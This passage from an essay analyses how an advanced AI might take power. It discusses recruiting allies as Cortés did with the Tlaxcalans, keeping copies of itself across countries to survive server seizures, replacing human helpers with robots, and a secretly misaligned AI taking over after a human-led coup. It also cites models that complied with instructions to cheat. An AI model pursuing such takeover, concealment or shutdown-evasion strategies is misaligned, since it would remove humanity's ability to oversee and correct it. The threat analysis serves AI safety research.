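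Refusals add to the risk of discovery. If a payer needs ten people and half of those it asks refuse, ten others will have turned the offer down. If each of them has a 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that none does is 35%. More persuasive messages might reduce the number of refusals, but sending more messages would also give more people something to report.

### No court, no force and no refuge

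An AI hiring for itself would need a person or company to sign leases and employ staff, as Andon Labs does for Luna. That intermediary could take the money, and the AI could not sue. Human criminals can't sue each other either, but they have other ways to enforce a deal.

Many of those ways rely on force or intimidation, such as seizing recruits' passports on the way to Sudan. An AI could withhold pay or threaten to expose someone's secrets, but it would have to hire other people to do anything physical. Those people could also cheat it, and whoever they were sent to punish might offer them more money.

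A human payer can run away, but an AI needs computers, and police have shut down criminals' servers before. In January 2021, police from eight countries took over the servers behind Emotet, a network of infected computers that criminals rented to one another. Emotet came back about ten months later. An advanced AI would probably need much more powerful computers than Emotet did, which would make it easier to find. But it might keep copies of itself in several countries, so closing one site wouldn't necessarily stop it.

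Governments might help one another close the rest. Rival states have worked together against a common nuisance before. American, Chinese, Russian and European warships all patrolled against Somali pirates from 2008. The International Maritime Bureau counted 237 attacks by Somali pirates in 2011 and 15 in 2013, although armed guards on merchant ships also contributed to the fall.

Pirates had little to offer the governments hunting them, but a government might protect an AI that offered it money, weapons designs or help against its enemies, as North Korea protects its hackers. States are more likely to unite against it if they believe the AI threatens all of them, and less likely if each thinks it can use the AI against the others.

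### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo offers a precedent that depends much less on wages. In a 2020 essay, he argued that three expeditions in the early sixteenth century show how a small group of outsiders can take over a much larger society. Hernán Cortés set out for Mexico in 1519 with 600 men, 16 horses and ten cannon, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*, and captured the Aztec capital two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532 with fewer than 200 men. Afonso de Albuquerque seized key ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1507 and 1515.

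Kokotajlo thinks technology gave the European conquerors an advantage, but not an overwhelming one. He attributes much of their success to diplomacy and strategy, which they had practised in earlier conquests. By analogy, an AI might need only a moderate advantage over humans to take control, and no miraculous new weapons. He suggests that people with AI advisers might defeat people without them, and that the AIs might end up in charge.

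Local allies were essential to Cortés in Mexico. In June 1520 the Mexica drove him out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, and killed hundreds of his men. He retreated to Tlaxcala, a state that had fought the Mexica for decades. The Mexica offered Tlaxcala peace, and at least one of its leaders wanted to accept, but the others chose to shelter the Spaniards. Cortés gained other allies too, and in 1521 he retook the city after a three-month siege, according to Christianity Today's *Hernando Cortés*. About 900 Spaniards took part, alongside tens of thousands of local fighters.

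The Tlaxcalans stayed with Cortés after the defeat because sending him away would have left them facing the same enemy. Soldiers working only for wages would have had little reason to stay. In the loyalty condition, victory was worth much more to the Tlaxcalans than any wage premium. They also fed, armed and led their own men, so Cortés didn't have to pay them. In return, he had to fight the people they wanted to fight, and he couldn't order them to do something else.

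An AI might be well suited to finding such allies. Cortés at first needed two interpreters, one between Spanish and Maya and another between Maya and Nahuatl, the language of the Mexica. An AI could negotiate with dozens of groups at once in their own languages, and money would help it make useful offers. But unlike hired guards, who can usually ask only for more pay, allies with their own armies and quarrels could bargain for a share of the power.

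Critics of the precedent think it overstates the role of cunning. Smallpox killed thousands of people in Tenochtitlan, and Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* considers smallpox as important to the conquest as military resources and strategy. Disease had also reached the Inca empire before Pizarro, who arrived near the end of a civil war. Kokotajlo replies that disease didn't help the Portuguese in the Indian Ocean, and that even if disease had reduced the American empires' strength by 90%, they would still have been far stronger on paper than the invaders. His critics answer that a society that loses so many people may no longer be able to organise a defence.

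They also think he underestimates the technology. The Mexica and Inca had no steel weapons or horses, and Portugal's ships and guns gave it a major advantage at sea. Afonso's conquests were mostly ports, which are easier for a naval power to take and hold than an inland empire. He also had the support of a kingdom, though a distant one.

Kokotajlo argues that he didn't cherry-pick his cases because all three conquerors came from the same part of Europe within a few decades, but others from there did much worse. Ferdinand Magellan, a Portuguese captain sailing for Spain, died in the Philippines in 1521 after taking one local ruler's side against another. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida with about 300 men in 1528, and only four survived.

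Cortés's alliance with the Tlaxcalans shows that a small outside force doesn't need to hire an army if it can find one with a reason to fight. It is less clear that this would work for an AI that people already feared. The Tlaxcalans couldn't have known how many Spaniards would follow Cortés, and after the victory he asserted Spanish authority over them too. People who knew that an AI wanted control of their country would have more warning. Some might still accept its help if they were losing a war, because their enemy would seem more dangerous.

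### Soldiers who refuse, and robots that wouldn't

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, considers how a few people could use AI to seize a country. It starts from the fact that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers. Some of them will refuse illegal or immoral orders, and Forethought considers such refusals one of the most important checks on power in history.

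The leaders of the Soviet coup of August 1991, for example, wanted to seize the Russian parliament building, but commanders of the KGB's elite Alpha unit were unwilling to attack, and the coup collapsed within three days. Refusal doesn't always work. In 1989 a Chinese general, Xu Qinxian, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but the government replaced him, and the army killed at least hundreds of people.

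Hiring foreigners, such as Bob Denard's men in the Comoros, is an old way around this check, because they owe no loyalty to the country's laws or people. But whoever takes power that way still needs the cooperation of the country's army and officials.

Robots that could fully replace soldiers and workers would remove the need for that cooperation and for hiring. They would also obey orders that people might refuse. In the die-roll experiment, Köbis and colleagues told four AI models, all now outdated, to cheat completely. One complied 79% of the time and the others 98%. Explicit rules against cheating reduced compliance, but an AI that controlled the robots could leave such rules out.

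Forethought describes four ways that military AI could enable a coup. Armed forces might build systems that obey one leader too readily, or someone might build a secret loyalty into them. Someone could also hack the systems, or secretly build a new robot force. The first three require a military that already uses highly autonomous weapons. A secret build-up instead requires factories and materials, so it would probably depend on human workers until robots could do most of the work.

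These scenarios mostly involve a human leader, but Forethought also considers what would happen if the AI were secretly misaligned. The leader's coup might succeed at first, and the AI could then take power for itself, gaining an army and a government without having paid anyone.

Cost could favour robots too. Forethought cites an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to own and run, a figure that could fall below $1 with large-scale production. The hired people in the earlier example cost $7,500 a month each, or about $47 an hour for a 160-hour month.

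| Source of labour | Cost per hour | Hours that $1 billion would buy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hired people, including other costs | $47 | 21 million |
| Humanoid robots at the current estimate | $18 | 56 million |
| Humanoid robots after mass production | $1 | 1 billion |

An hour of robot work isn't yet equivalent to an hour of human work, because today's robots can't do most of what a person can. But if robots become as capable as people, they would be cheaper than the hired people in the example, even at the current cost estimate. They also wouldn't demand back pay or sell information to the police.

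Human helpers would be in a worse position if the payer were an AI. Forethought warns that a leader with enough robots could replace even loyal supporters, and an AI's human allies would face the same danger. They would have the most bargaining power while the AI still depended on them.

Robots would also create risks of discovery. An AI that bought thousands of them would need a seller, a delivery address and somewhere to repair them, and the manufacturer might be able to disable them remotely. An AI that built its own robots would avoid the seller, but it would first need a factory.
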